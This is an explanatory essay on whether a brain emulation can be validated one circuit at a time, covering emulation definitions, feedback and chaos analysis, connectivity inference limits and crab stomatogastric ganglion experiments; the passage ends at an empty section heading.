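# Can a brain emulation be validated one part at a time?

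## What brain emulation is and why the order of work is disputed

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a nervous system as well as its behaviour. In the full version, whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software and run it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. People who take the project seriously can disagree about the order of the work. One proposal, the parts-first order, is to emulate separate circuits and validate each one before running an integrated whole. Validating a model means testing it against measurements that were not used to build it. The rival proposal, early integration, is to join the parts before each has been validated separately.

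Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals push its voltage past a threshold. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a fruit fly brain has about 140,000, and the worm *C. elegans* has 302 in its entire body.

A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes briefly after heavy use and more lastingly when an animal learns.

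A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers make one by cutting dead tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing each slice under an electron microscope and tracing every cell through the stack. Complete connectomes exist for *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

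Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses respond. The chemicals involved, such as dopamine and neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules), can drift well beyond the synapse that released them, and electron microscope images show very little of them. Two circuits with identical wiring diagrams may therefore behave differently.

### Emulation, simulation and the inputs that both need

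The standard definitions of simulation and emulation come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop. In its strict sense, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

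Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x, an input I and an output O. The rule f gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the rule g gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with state X and rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

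This standard is too strict for brains if taken literally. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model should then do something the original might have done, and a validator should compare ranges and patterns of activity instead of requiring every spike to match to the millisecond.

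The input I causes more trouble when testing parts. A whole brain's input comes from the senses and the body, but the input to a circuit deep inside the brain is mostly the activity of other neurons, and experimenters rarely record all of them. A test can also try only some inputs, while F is the same rule as f only if the two agree on every input the circuit could receive.

That limit appears even in single cells. A detailed model neuron may consist of thousands of small electrical compartments, which modellers merge to simplify it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that there is no settled rule for how many compartments are enough. The number depends partly on the test conditions, such as how complicated the incoming spike patterns are.

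### What the 2008 roadmap asks of a whole and of its parts

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria.

| Level | Criterion | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects of a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A one-to-one match between objects in the scan and objects in the model |
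| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than to any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
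| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the three versions of level 6 as philosophically awkward and work mainly with levels 1 to 5. They say their levels leave out "partial brain emulations", including those of single circuits, but they count these as milestones and suggest the retina, an invertebrate ganglion (a cluster of neurons) and a circuit in the primary visual cortex as candidates. Every criterion from level 3 upwards describes something a whole brain does, and a lone circuit could show at most a local version of slow-wave sleep.

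Two of the roadmap's assumptions are the main reasons to expect that good parts will make a good whole. Scale separation is the assumption that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which the fine structure stops mattering to what happens above. Lasers have this property, since physicists can predict how the light builds up and dies away without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. Component tractability is the assumption that scientists can understand the components at the lowest emulated level well enough to model them accurately. If both assumptions hold, and the model also has the interactions between components right, the large-scale behaviour follows from the small-scale rules, so nobody needs a theory of how the brain produces thought.

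This makes an understanding of the parts sufficient in principle, but it supports the parts-first order less than it seems to. Most participants at the 2007 workshop expected the right level to lie somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside small compartments of cells, so the components in that assumption would be neurons, synapses and pieces of neurons. Parts-first proposals concern circuits and regions, which are components in a much looser sense. Scale separation would also let a modeller ignore only the finer detail within a neuron, not the other neurons around it.

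Sandberg and Bostrom think subsystem tests are informative. They propose emulating particular neural systems at several resolutions and comparing each emulation with the biological original. If a coarse model matches the original, scale separation holds for that subsystem. But they warn that even for much-studied systems such as cortical columns and the hippocampus, poor knowledge of inputs, outputs and actual function "may make development of emulation methods very hard". They would therefore start with the retina, which has an accessible layout and a fairly well understood function, then move to the lateral geniculate nucleus (the relay between eye and cortex) and the visual cortex, because each stage would have reasonably well-defined inputs from the one before. This is partly a parts-first order, but it works best for signals that travel forward from the eye, because the visual cortex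 also sends signals back to the relay that a retinal model cannot supply.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, was blunter. He told Luke Muehlhauser in 2014 that the document was not a roadmap at all, because it concentrated on collecting structural data and neglected how to work out what an unknown piece of brain does. Koene proposed drawing a box around a piece of brain, deciding which input and output signals matter, and deriving the function that turns inputs into outputs. He wanted researchers to show that they could divide neural tissue into small subsystems, characterise each one and the connections between them, and rebuild the function of the whole. This seems to favour working on parts first, but he added that validation "will be tough if small pieces of tissue are arbitrarily chosen", and he too suggested starting with the retina, or else a very small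 animal. Isolating the retina cuts fewer incoming connections than isolating an arbitrary cube of cortex, which has them on every side.

### The 2025 definitions

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues tried to define how much a model must contain to count as a brain emulation. Their "minimal brain emulation" sets minimum requirements on seven scales: accuracy of connectivity, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity (change in connections with activity), detail of individual neurons, neuromodulation, and time resolution. The neuromodulation scale, for example, runs from none, through a single chemical such as dopamine, to several interacting systems with feedback. The scale for share of neurons runs from those in a small circuit to those in roughly the whole body.

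A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, how well the model's predictions match a biological reference, as a separate quantity. Faithfulness is more commonly called fidelity, and Linssen and Koene would measure it in both the network's dynamics and the emulated individual's skills. A circuit model could have a detailed mechanism but poor fidelity, or high fidelity that has been shown on only one test.

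Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a looser list of what a viable emulation needs: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. He says no existing model had all of these. He explains that the missing data matter so much because a digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers that modellers have to set from recordings. Even a cell with only a few synapses has at least hundreds of these numbers.

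Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. This threshold stops people from using the phrase for a patch of cortex, but it is a crude guide to which inputs are missing. Ten percent of the worm's neurons is 30 cells, and Koene remarked to Muehlhauser that the worm's 302 neurons are so specialised that they resemble 302 different brain regions. In a human brain, so few neurons release dopamine that a model could meet the threshold without including any of them.

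They don't say whether an emulation must include the entire body and nervous system or whether researchers can isolate the brain, "or even specific regions like the cortex or cerebellum". They leave that question, the most important one for the parts-first order, to experiment.

### Why welfare favours starting with parts

There is also a moral case for the parts-first order, though it appears in none of these technical documents. Sandberg and Bostrom left ethics out of their workshop, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave it out of their survey. If an accurate emulation of a mouse's brain might feel what a mouse feels, then every faulty early version might suffer, and researchers could run many copies. A lone circuit seems much less likely to feel anything. Sandberg told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume an emulated system "could have the same mental processes as what you're trying to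 emulate". This is consistent with the principle of analogy for virtual animals that he proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2016). On that assumption, an emulated retina could have the same inner life as a real one, and most people would say a retina has none.

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom observe that if mental states depend on physical ones, a sufficiently detailed functional brain emulation (level 3) would also meet some or all of the higher criteria, which include having a mind. The first model to show the basic activity of a whole brain might therefore also be the first that could suffer, and it would be an early and probably defective model. People who want to postpone that moment would like to find as many defects as possible in circuits first.

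### The engineering argument

The reply is that circuits are the wrong place to look for defects. It runs in five steps.

1. In an intact animal, a circuit's activity depends on inputs from outside it, on neuromodulators and on loops that pass through the rest of the brain.
2. Isolating the circuit removes all of these.
3. So a match or a mismatch between model and biology in isolation says little about how the model would behave in an intact brain.
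4. So researchers can test fidelity only after integration.
5. So the parts-first order fails, because it asks for validated parts before there is a whole in which to validate them.

Step 1 is hard to deny in general. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "probably crucial" to model all the modulatory interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. They also cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop perceptual and intellectual deficits within days, and that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision. These findings don't establish how much any given circuit depends on what is outside it, and a retina surely depends on it less than the hippocampus does.

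Step 3 is easier to judge with the roadmap's notation, adding a term m for neuromodulators so that the circuit's rule becomes f(I, m, x). A test with no outside input and no modulators compares F(0, 0, X) with f(0, 0, x), which doesn't show whether the two match at other values of I and m. For example, if dopamine doubled the strength of certain synapses and the modeller had left it out, the model could match the tissue perfectly in a dish without dopamine but would be wrong in the animal whenever dopamine was present.

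Mismatches need more careful interpretation because their meaning depends on what the model is compared with. If an isolated model fails to match recordings from an intact animal, the model may be correct but lack input. If it fails to match tissue in the same isolated state, the model is wrong, provided that cutting the tissue out has not changed the tissue's own properties. Even then, the error may occur only under conditions that never arise in the living animal. It still counts as an error under the strict definition of emulation, which requires F and f to agree everywhere, but someone who cares only about fidelity in normal life could ignore it.

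### Three kinds of test

Experimenters can test a component in at least three ways, but step 4 is worded as though isolation were the only alternative to integration. The argument applies more strongly to some of these ways than to others.

An isolated test removes the component's outside inputs. Steps 2 and 3 describe this case, and the argument is at its strongest here.

In a driven test, the experimenter feeds the model recorded or invented inputs that do not react to its output. Artificial activity that stands in for unmodelled brain regions is called surrogate input. A driven test can cover realistic values of I, and of m too if someone has measured the modulators, which answers much of step 2. But it leaves the feedback loops between the model and the rest of the brain broken. If part of a living brain sent out a wrong signal, neighbouring regions would respond by sending back something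 different, and the error might grow or die away. In a driven test, the recording continues unchanged, and its correct inputs keep correcting the model's activity, which can make a poor model look better than it is.

A replacement test puts the model in the place of a component in a living nervous system, where it exchanges signals with the rest. Koene cited Theodore Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus as proof that system identification can work on a small scale. Sandberg and Bostrom describe roughly the reverse, in which a simulated body would ideally prove itself by "fooling" a real animal connected to it. A replacement test provides real inputs and closed loops without an emulated whole brain. However, the model still can't respond to dopamine as the living tissue around it does unless somebody measures the dopamine and feeds the value in. The method also needs a living animal or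 patient, so it shifts some of the welfare burden instead of removing it.

### How strong is the claim?

People who say that testing a lone circuit proves little might mean any of three things.

The mildest claim is that isolated tests are insufficient, because a model can pass them and still fail in the intact brain. The dopamine example is enough to show that this can happen. This claim is not a serious problem for the parts-first order, which could keep its early tests and add others later.

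A stronger claim is that isolated tests are uninformative, meaning that models that would be accurate in the intact brain and models that would not are equally likely to pass (P(pass | accurate) = P(pass | inaccurate)). This seems implausible as a general rule. If a modeller mislabelled a circuit's inhibitory synapses as excitatory, the isolated model would probably show runaway firing that the real tissue did not, and a test that catches such errors even some of the time is informative. The claim might hold for particular circuits, such as those that fall silent without input, because almost any model can reproduce silence.

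The boldest claim is that only a running whole brain can be tested. Step 5 depends on this claim, because if driven or replacement tests reveal anything about fidelity, researchers can partly validate the parts before joining them. Joining the parts does not guarantee a good test either. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, so even a complete model could be compared with only a partial record.

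The whole brain also doesn't have to be large. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend building and validating detailed emulations of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies before attempting mammals. Someone could accept the boldest claim, integrate the parts of a fly emulation early, and still want to know how much of a mouse or human brain can be checked in pieces.

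## When correct parts guarantee a correct whole: the theory

In principle, researchers could check an emulation of an entire mouse or human brain one piece at a time. If a model of a circuit gives the same outputs as the original for every series of inputs it could receive, replacing the circuit with the model changes nothing elsewhere in the brain. The proof is short, but each of its conditions is hard to meet in practice.

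### The substitution argument

We can divide a brain into one circuit and everything else. Let u(t) be everything the circuit receives at time step t, including spikes from other regions and the concentrations of neuromodulators, and let y(t) be everything it sends out. The circuit is then a rule P that turns its starting state x(0) and its inputs so far into its next output: y(t+1) = P(x(0), u(0), ..., u(t)). The rest of the brain is a rule of the same kind, which turns its own starting state, the signals from the senses and the circuit's outputs so far into u(t).

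Now take a model M that agrees with P on every possible series of inputs, and swap it in.

1. At time 0 the model starts in a state equivalent to the circuit's, so it sends the same output, y(0).
2. The rest of the brain has received exactly what the circuit would have sent, so it returns the same input, u(0).
3. The model has received exactly what the circuit would have received, so by assumption its next output, y(1), is also the same.
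4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat at every later moment, so no difference ever arises.

The swap leaves the brain's activity unchanged, so the same reasoning covers replacing a second circuit, then a third, until the whole brain is software. The argument still holds if synapses sometimes fail by chance, as long as the model gives every possible next output the same probability as the circuit would, given all the inputs and outputs so far.

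The model only has to match the circuit's outputs for every input. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it can be a mere simulation of the circuit. The assembled brain would still reproduce how its circuits act on one another, so it would count as an emulation at that coarser level of detail.

However, the proof fails if the circuit and the rest of the brain influence each other through any channel that u and y leave out, and a wiring diagram leaves out several. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a signalling gas that passes through cell membranes and can act 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from where it was released, and electric currents that spread from active neurons to their neighbours. They think the currents matter only locally, if at all. But a circuit modelled separately from the surrounding tissue has a boundary, and both the gas and the currents cross it without a synapse.

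### Why passing a test is not the same as matching everywhere

Real tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a circuit's possible inputs. Suppose a circuit has only ten incoming fibres, each of which either fires or stays silent in each of 20 successive milliseconds. That allows 2^200 input patterns, or about 10^60. Neuromodulators add to the number of conditions to test. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008. No single circuit responds to all of them, but even ten that are each either present or absent would multiply the number of conditions by 1,024.

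So every validation relies on generalising from tested inputs to untested ones. This is reasonable where a circuit's response changes smoothly, or where the modeller has good independent evidence for the equations of the individual cells. It is riskier near a threshold, such as a dopamine concentration at which a circuit suddenly starts to produce a rhythm.

The proof uses only the input histories that the intact brain would send, a far smaller set than all conceivable inputs. A driven test with recordings from a behaving animal samples that set directly. An isolated test samples a single history, with no outside input, and the intact brain may never produce it.

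Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cite evidence that synapses between certain large neurons in slices of rat cortex release transmitter for about 50 percent of the spikes that reach them. The estimate for the same connections in a living animal is about 10 percent. A model could reproduce the slice perfectly and still transmit about five times too often in the animal if it left out whatever changes the release rate. The calcium concentration in the fluid around the cells is one such factor, so u should include calcium as well as spikes.

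The other difficulty is that real models match only approximately. A slightly wrong output causes the rest of the brain to send back slightly different inputs, which may lie outside the range of the recordings. The model therefore has to be accurate somewhat beyond normal activity, and how far beyond depends on how much feedback amplifies or dampens small errors.

### How feedback changes the size of an error

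Suppose a model circuit, given the correct inputs, produces an output that is wrong by e, say 2 percent of the normal firing rate. The loop gain, g, is the strength of the feedback from the rest of the brain. If the circuit's output deviates by a small amount d, the returning signals shift it by a further g × d. The feedback reinforces the deviation when g is positive and opposes it when g is negative.

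Once activity settles, the total deviation consists of the model's own error plus the contribution of the feedback:

d = e + g × d, and therefore d = e/(1 − g).

Following the error round the loop gives the same answer. The error contributes e at first, then g × e after one trip, g² × e after two, and so on. These terms add up to e/(1 − g) as long as g is between −1 and 1.

| Loop gain g | Error in a driven test, e | Deviation after integration, d |
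|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 200% |
| −0.9 | 2% | about 1% |

The middle column stays the same because a driven test cuts the loop and so measures only e. Models with the same score in driven tests could be excellent in one brain region and useless in another.

The 200 percent figure means that activity would leave the range in which anyone had tested the model. It isn't a literal prediction, because the formula assumes that deviations are small and that g stays constant, whereas firing rates cannot fall below zero or rise above a maximum. Outside the tested range, activity might settle into some other pattern or keep diverging until the cells reached their limits.

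Near g = 1, the model's error also affects the loop gain. If the model responds 2 percent too strongly to all its inputs, a loop gain of 0.99 becomes 1.01, and the linear theory no longer predicts that activity settles. Delay can make negative feedback unstable too. With g = −1.1, the formula gives a deviation of only 0.95 percent, but if the signal takes a full time step to go round the loop, each trip reverses the error and makes it a tenth larger, so the error oscillates and grows.

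A circuit with many outputs has many loop gains, so g becomes a matrix G and the formula becomes d = (I − G)⁻¹e. Some patterns of error then grow while others shrink, so two models with the same average error can behave quite differently after integration. Having many parts does less harm if their errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel. If 100 circuits feed the same target equally and each has its own random 2 percent error, the combined input will typically be wrong by about 0.2 percent. But parts built by the same methods will probably share some mistakes, such as a missing neuromodulator, and these do not average out.

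*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* estimates the strength of feedback in real brains by fitting a network model to neural recordings. The model's "recurrency", R, describes how strongly the neurons within a network drive one another, and the best fit was about 0.82. When the researchers reduced R to 0.1, they had to roughly triple the external noise to keep the neurons' variability the same, so the network's own connections had been multiplying that variability about threefold. R is not the g of any particular circuit, because it describes a whole network of connections rather than one circuit's path out and back. The result suggests that feedback is too strong to ignore, though on average it amplifies far less than the hundredfold at g = 0.99.

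### Chaos and the softer standard

The feedback formula describes errors that settle down, but in a chaotic system errors grow roughly exponentially. If an error grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, a model a thousand times more accurate would stay close to the original for only 150 milliseconds longer.

Some evidence suggests that cortex is this sensitive. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from inside neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the region that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced another 28, activity would quickly explode, so something, presumably inhibition, must cancel most of the effect on overall firing, though the pattern of spikes still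 changes. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.

This would be fatal if an emulation had to match the original spike for spike, but the original brain would fail that test too. If a rat's cortex could be reset to exactly the same state and run again, random events at its synapses would soon make its activity diverge from the first run. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard therefore requires only that the emulation's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

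Besides checking the size of momentary errors against this standard, a validator should compare long-run averages. Synaptic noise pushes a neuron's voltage up at one moment and down at the next, but a wrong parameter keeps pushing it the same way. A model neuron whose voltage was always 1 millivolt too high would be well within the range that London and colleagues calculated, but it would fire too often for as long as the model ran, and positive feedback could enlarge the excess.

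What else to compare depends on how the brain uses spikes. London and colleagues argue that with so much noise, cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates. Relying on spike timing would require very large, fast voltage jumps to override the noise, and they saw few of these. If they are right, a model that matched the firing rates would not need to match the exact timing. However, *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* cites experiments in turtle and human cortex in which a single spike set off a reliable sequence of others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that individual spikes don't matter.

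Monteforte and Wolf (2012), in *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits*, challenged the mechanism that London and colleagues proposed. In their simplified model of a cortical circuit, an extra spike barely changes firing rates but quickly scrambles which neurons fire when. The model isn't strictly chaotic, because a small enough disturbance dies away. A larger one, such as a single missing spike, pushes the network onto a different path. An error in a component might therefore do no lasting harm below a certain threshold and a great deal above it. This threshold seems to shrink as a network gains neurons and connections, which is one reason to be careful about testing a scaled-down network in place of a full-sized one.

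Nolte and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex in detail, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the circuit's state and resumed it twice from exactly that state, which no animal experiment can do, with different random events at the synapses each time. Within 20 milliseconds, the typical difference between the two runs had passed half of its eventual size. They then kept all the random events the same in both runs and added one spike to one neuron in one of them. The runs diverged more slowly, but eventually almost as far.

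In their next experiment, they recorded all the spikes arriving at each neuron and played them back, so that a neuron's output could no longer affect the others. With the random events again fixed, the same kind of extra spike now caused only a small disturbance that soon faded. This experiment replaced the earlier closed loop with a driven test of each cell, and the comparison shows how testing parts with recorded inputs can hide sensitivity. Both experiments used the same simulated neurons, so the comparison doesn't measure how accurate those neurons are.

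But the loops responsible for the chaos were mostly local. When Nolte and colleagues surrounded their piece of cortex with six more, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, the central piece diverged only slightly faster than it had alone. Testing the whole piece with its internal connections running would have revealed the chaos without the rest of the brain.

Input can also limit chaos. In the same simulation, weak signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses to the cortex, briefly made spikes repeatable to within milliseconds. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* similarly describes chaotic model networks whose responses to a changing signal vary less than one might expect. A validator can therefore compare spike timing more strictly during stimulation than at rest. But strong input can also hide errors in the model's internal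 connections, so a careful validator would test the model in both conditions.

### What recordings leave undetermined

The argument so far assumes that researchers know the circuit's rule P. Usually they have to infer much of it from recordings that omit most of the circuit's inputs.

Two unconnected neurons, A and B, will tend to fire together if a third neuron, which nobody is recording, excites them both. A model fitted to recordings of A and B may therefore include a connection from A to B. The model will predict B's activity quite well in new recordings made under the same conditions, and it will pass a driven test. But if an experimenter silences A, the model will predict that B fires less, while the real B will fire as before. Perturbation tests, which compare how the model and the animal respond when someone activates, silences or chemically alters chosen neurons, therefore reveal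 errors that ordinary recordings do not.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. According to *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, unrecorded activity that is correlated over time causes systematic errors in estimates of how neurons affect one another and how they respond to the outside world. The errors are worse where neurons are strongly coupled, but better methods of fitting the models can reduce them.

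Sometimes the recordings barely constrain the loop gain. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* tries many combinations of internal connection strengths in a model of motor cortex, and calculates for each the outside input that best reproduces the recorded activity. A wide range of combinations fitted about equally well, from no connections between neurons, with outside input producing all the activity, to strong connections tuned to the direction of movement. A driven test on the same activity could not tell these models apart, yet they would respond very differently to an error.

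Recording more neurons isn't always enough to infer their connections correctly, as Das and Fiete (2020) show in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*. They simulated networks with known connections, then tried to recover those connections from the activity using inference methods. In networks with strong feedback, the methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. The bias remained with unlimited data and with every neuron in the network recorded. It arises because the equations used for inference never exactly match the ones that generated the activity, and the same is bound to be true of a real brain. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) suggests that suppressing the network with a simple input and recording while its activity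 is far from normal might reduce the bias. Researchers could apply this kind of perturbation to a circuit without emulating the rest of the brain.

With a connectome, the modeller can delete the false connection if electron microscope images show no synapse from A to B. But the images leave the strengths of synapses and the electrical properties of cells uncertain, and different combinations of these can produce the same rhythm. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) says that realistic models of spiking networks are necessarily underconstrained even with the best available data on connections. Modellers therefore have to explore the range of values that the data allow.

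Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons one would need to record, given a connectome, for a model to predict the activity of the rest. They used pairs of artificial networks, with a "teacher" standing in for the animal and a "student" that had the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties. Training adjusted these properties to make the student reproduce the teacher's activity. When the student was trained only to perform the teacher's task, its internal activity often differed from the teacher's despite the shared wiring. Training it to also match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons brought its activity closer to the teacher's in the unrecorded neurons as well. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* likewise reports that a fixed wiring diagram permits many patterns of activity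 and that recordings from a few neurons can identify the correct one.

A few recordings might be so informative partly because a connectome can leave few unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons could have up to a million connection strengths. If the connectome supplies those, and each cell has just two unknown properties, such as its threshold and its sensitivity to input, only 2,000 numbers remain to be determined. Each recorded neuron's activity also provides some information about the unrecorded neurons that drive it.

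This is encouraging for the parts-first order, but the setting is favourable. The teacher and student use the same kind of equations and differ only in their parameter values, whereas Das and Fiete's result depends on the model's equations being wrong. A circuit cut from a larger brain also receives inputs from neurons outside its connectome, and recordings from a small sample of the neurons inside may not be enough to infer those inputs.

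### Which steps of the engineering argument follow

The argument's first step is that a circuit's activity depends on the rest of the brain. Theory cannot settle this, because we have to measure whether a given circuit has a loop gain of 0.2 or 0.95. The second step is that isolating the circuit removes these influences, which is true by definition for any influence from outside it. But chaos that arises within a piece of cortex can survive isolation.

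Theory supports a limited version of the third step, that isolated tests reveal little about behaviour in an intact brain, because an error that looks small in isolation may become large once the parts are connected. How much a test reveals depends on how far normal conditions differ from isolation and how strong the feedback is, and both have to be measured.

The fourth step, that researchers can test fidelity only after integration, does not follow, because the substitution argument does not require an emulated whole. Researchers can also rearrange the feedback formula to calculate how accurate a part must be before they integrate it: e = (1 − g) × d. If they accept a deviation (d) of 5 percent in the whole, the part's own error (e) may be up to 2.5 percent at g = 0.5, 0.5 percent at g = 0.9 and 0.05 percent at g = 0.99. They cannot work out g from the circuit alone, since it depends on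 everything the signals pass through on their way back. A living brain already contains all of that, so an experimenter could stimulate the circuit slightly and measure how much extra activity returns, although separating the returning signals from the circuit's own immediate response would be difficult.

Validating the parts first therefore fails only for circuits whose feedback is so strong, or whose chemistry is so poorly measured, that no achievable test of the part could be strict enough. Some circuits deep in the cortex may be like this. A retina receives very little feedback from the brain, so its loop gain is close to zero. A 5 percent error in a driven test that covered normal conditions would still be about 5 percent after integration.

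## What happens to living circuits when they are cut off

Biologists have long measured how heavily a circuit relies on the rest of the nervous system by cutting the connections between them and recording what the circuit does next. If little changes, the isolated circuit fairly represents how the circuit behaves when connected.

### A stomach circuit in a dish

The classic case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons on the stomach of a crab or lobster. It contains two circuits. The pyloric circuit drives a rhythm of roughly one cycle per second in the part of the stomach that filters food, and the gastric mill circuit drives a slower rhythm in the part that grinds it. Experimenters can remove the ganglion with its nerves and neighbouring ganglia, pin everything in a dish of cold salt water and record the pyloric rhythm for days.

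In the pyloric circuit, a single pacemaker neuron fires in bursts, and electrical junctions make two other neurons, the pyloric dilators, burst along with it. These three neurons inhibit the rest of the circuit. As the inhibition wears off, the lateral pyloric neuron fires first, followed by a small group of pyloric constrictor neurons. The pacemaker then begins the next cycle. All the chemical synapses in the circuit are inhibitory, so the timing depends largely on how quickly each cell rebounds.

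Three nearby ganglia supply the stomatogastric ganglion with neuromodulators through one nerve. Blocking or cutting that nerve removes this supply but leaves the circuit's own wiring alone. Few experiments in neuroscience separate modulation from everything else so neatly. *Mutual Suppression of Proximal and Distal Axonal Spike Initiation* points out that the living animal's rhythm also depends on hormones in the blood, which a ganglion in a dish lacks even when the nerve is intact.

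For comparison, *Long-term expression of two interacting motor pattern-generating networks in the stomatogastric system* (1998) describes muscle recordings of up to three months from freely behaving lobsters. Both networks' rhythms ran almost continuously, whether or not the animals had food.

### Cutting the modulatory nerve

*Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending* (Hamood, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) compared 115 crab ganglia before and half an hour after they lost the nerve's input. The average pyloric frequency fell from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles per second. Every ganglion slowed down, but only nine fell silent. Many specialists had the impression that silence was the usual outcome, which Hamood and colleagues attribute to the published figures. Papers about modulators tended to show rhythms that had nearly stopped, because modulators have the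 most visible effect on those.

The timing within each cycle changed too. Biologists describe it by phase, the fraction of the cycle that has passed when a neuron starts or stops firing. With the nerve intact, the lateral pyloric neuron started firing at about the same phase in fast and slow ganglia (the correlation between phase and frequency was 0.06). After the cut, it started earlier in the cycle in slower ganglia (the correlation was 0.83). Phase probably matters more to the animal than speed, because the muscles have to contract in the right sequence to move food along.

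Other animals and circuits depend on the nerve to different degrees. *Neuromodulatory Inputs Maintain Expression of a Lobster Motor Pattern-Generating Network* (Thoby-Brisson and Simmers, 1998) reports that in spiny lobsters without this input, the pyloric neurons quickly lost the ability to burst and the network fell silent. In the American lobster, the pacemaker group continues slowly, but the cells that normally follow it stop. The gastric mill rhythm is more fragile. Hamood and colleagues recount an early lobster experiment in which blocking the nerve abolished the gastric mill rhythm within minutes but only slowed the pyloric rhythm in the same ganglion. So the first step of the engineering argument, that a circuit's activity depends on what is outside it, holds to quite different degrees for two circuits that share about 30 cells.

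The crab data also allow a rough check of the third step, that behaviour in isolation is weak evidence of behaviour in the intact system. Across the 115 ganglia, the correlation between frequency before and after the cut was 0.41, so one accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in the other. A ganglion's frequency in isolation is therefore a poor guide to whether it ran faster than the others with the nerve intact. The order in which its neurons fire is much easier to predict, because it usually stays the same after the cut.

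The size of the effect also depends on the temperature at which the circuit is tested. More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal*, warmed and cooled crab ganglia between 9 and 30 °C. At 12 °C, close to the temperature of the crabs' tanks, removing the nerve's input cut the average frequency from 1.27 to 0.36 cycles per second, a loss of 72 percent. At 30 °C it fell from 2.75 to 2.08, a loss of 24 percent. The comparison is inexact because the averages exclude ganglia at temperatures where they lost their rhythm. Still, a researcher who tested only warm ganglia would conclude that the circuit depends little on its modulators.

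Modulators can even change which neurons belong to a circuit. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a neuron that fired only in time with the pyloric rhythm until the experimenters applied a particular peptide, after which it also took part in the gastric mill rhythm. This is a problem for Koene's proposal to draw a box around a piece of brain and work out its function, because studying the piece in plain salt water would miss this neuron's role in the gastric mill rhythm.

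### Does the rhythm come back?

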